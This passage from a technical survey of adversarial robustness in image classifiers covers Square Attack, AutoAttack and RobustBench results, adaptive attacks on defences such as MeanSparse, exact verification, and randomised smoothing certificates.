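Square Attack also revealed weaknesses in logit squeezing, a defence that trains a network to keep its logits small. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network's accuracy was 70.6% after one run of PGD, 5.0% after PGD with 10,000 restarts, and 2.6% after a single run of Square Attack. On the CIFAR-10 version of the defence, however, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 1.7%, compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

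On networks that researchers had already attacked heavily with white-box methods, random search came close to their best results and sometimes beat them. Against the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, 50 restarts of Square Attack left 88.25% accuracy, compared with the lowest published figure of 88.13%. On TRADES, another well-known MNIST defence, Square Attack reduced the lowest published accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%. Each image could take up to a million queries, so the method is suited to owners testing their own networks and is not a realistic attack on a hosted service.

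A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so a black-box attack that does much better suggests a problem with the gradients or the white-box attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework that automates the search for such problems, reports that its check flagged gradient masking in 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be below two-thirds.

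### AutoAttack and what it misses

AutoAttack runs Square Attack alongside three white-box attacks, so that a weakness in one is less likely to decide the result. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and the third searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The tester has no settings to choose, which makes results from different papers easier to compare.

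RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The paper that introduced it, *RobustBench*, cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robust accuracies reported in the defences' own papers. CIFAR-10 defences from three papers published in 2019 and 2020 keep less than 0.3% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The leaderboard is also open to attacks designed for a particular defence, and it lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network. In April 2026, that accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the AutoAttack result for 92 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks. Either AutoAttack finds nearly every error in networks with ordinary adversarial training, or few people have tried hard to beat it.

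The exceptions include defences that add a component to an already robust network. One, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Another passes the features through a neural ODE, which treats them as the starting point of a differential equation. The table compares each defence with the network it builds on.

| Added component and dataset | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
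|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 leader, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on an older network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four components appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but all four networks were less robust than the original under attacks better suited to them. For MeanSparse, the attackers ran PGD with a smooth replacement for the component that interfered with the gradients. For the neural ODE, they made adversarial examples for the original network and transferred them. Square Attack is part of AutoAttack, so it had missed these errors too, probably because it has a limited number of queries per picture. With more restarts, it can find errors that AutoAttack misses. Thirty restarts and one extra run of PGD lowered another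 defence's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. In that defence, only the most active units in each layer pass on a signal, so a tiny change can make the gradient jump.

### Robustness figures in 2026

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was still the one that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. It had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The leader in 2021 had 66.56%, according to *RobustBench* (2020). On CIFAR-100, the best figure on RobustBench was 42.66%.

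*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports ImageNet results for four strong networks at a budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the best two, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, classified 62.3% and 60.1% of 1,000 pictures correctly, compared with 63.9% and 61.7% under PGD with 100 steps. All four networks scored lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. With only 1,000 pictures, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

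Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.65% on unaltered pictures, 5.85 points below the best ordinary network, and the ten most robust ImageNet networks averaged 77.94%, 13.06 points below. The paper, published in July 2026, still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 75.28% accuracy under attack, although a better attack had already lowered that upper limit.

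Robust accuracy also covers only the ball around each test picture. Reznik and colleagues searched outside these balls, using an evolutionary search without gradients to adjust the inputs of an image generator until two robust ImageNet networks confidently gave the same picture different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched their choices about half the time. The average for each pair had to be 50%, because its two networks always gave different labels and every choice matched exactly one of them. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. Their labels matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

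Figures for vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, are harder to compare. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, including CLIP, SigLIP and PaliGemma. They used random colour changes, geometric masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style, and did not limit the size of the changes. Models trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, failed on an average of 27.9% of the pictures they had originally classified correctly, compared with 34.3% for conventionally trained classifiers. DINOv2-G, which learned from pictures without labels or captions, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%.

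These changes don't adapt to the model's answers, so the results are failure rates under particular kinds of change, not robust accuracies. The same is true of Xu and colleagues' test of CLIP. When CLIP chose among ten captions, uniform noise made it fail on an average of 6.7% of tries at a limit of 8/255 and 9.4% at 16/255. A gradient attack within the same limits would almost certainly succeed far more often.

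### Exact verification

A certificate proves that the ball contains no error, which a failed search cannot do. An exact verifier represents the network as a set of equations and either finds a permitted picture that the network mislabels or proves that none exists.

If a verifier fixes which units of a ReLU network are active, the network becomes linear and is easy to check. But a unit that is active for some permitted pictures and inactive for others splits the problem into two cases. With 30 such units, there can be about a billion cases. A larger radius leaves more units undecided, so verification takes more computation. Verifiers can often rule out many cases together, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The collision network that Webb and colleagues used had only 19 ReLU units, few enough for exact verification.

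Methods that need less computation replace the set of possible outputs with a larger and simpler set that contains it. If every output in the larger set gives the correct label, the picture is certified. If not, there may or may not be an error. Webb and colleagues tried one such method, by Wong and Kolter, on a small MNIST network. It needed too much memory at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 it worked only after the network had trained for a while against perturbations. Verifiers have become much faster since 2018, but large networks remain difficult to verify.

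Researchers can also train a network to be easy to certify. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network that is provably robust on 32.24% of test pictures at 8/255. AutoAttack finds no error on 32.64%, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, which differ by about 40 pictures in 10,000. This kind of training lowers accuracy, and the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The leading network's measured robust accuracy is far higher, at 73.71%, but has no comparable proof.

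### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network by certifying a different classifier built from it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, submits them all to the original network, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives this label with a probability of at least $p_A > 1/2$, the smoothed label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

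$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For an ordinary network, this is the formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict the distance to the nearest error. For the smoothed classifier it is a guarantee, because moving the picture slightly leaves the cloud of noisy copies mostly where it was, and a flat boundary is the worst case for how much the vote can shift.

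If the network gives the same label to all 10,000 noisy copies, the $3/n$ limit lets the tester be 95% confident that $p_A$ is at least 99.97%. With $\sigma = 0.25$, that certifies a radius of 0.86 for the smoothed classifier. It would not rule out an error in the original network at a much smaller distance. The radius grows slowly with the number of copies, and would reach 1.13 if a million copies all received the same label.

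Certifying each picture takes thousands of queries, and stronger noise makes the network itself less accurate. The guarantee is also much weaker for ℓ∞ changes. On a CIFAR-10 picture, covering every change of up to 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, strong enough to obscure much of the picture, gives a radius of 1.72 even if all 10,000 copies get the same label. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, the radius of 0.86 guarantees the label only against changes of up to about half a brightness step per value, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.
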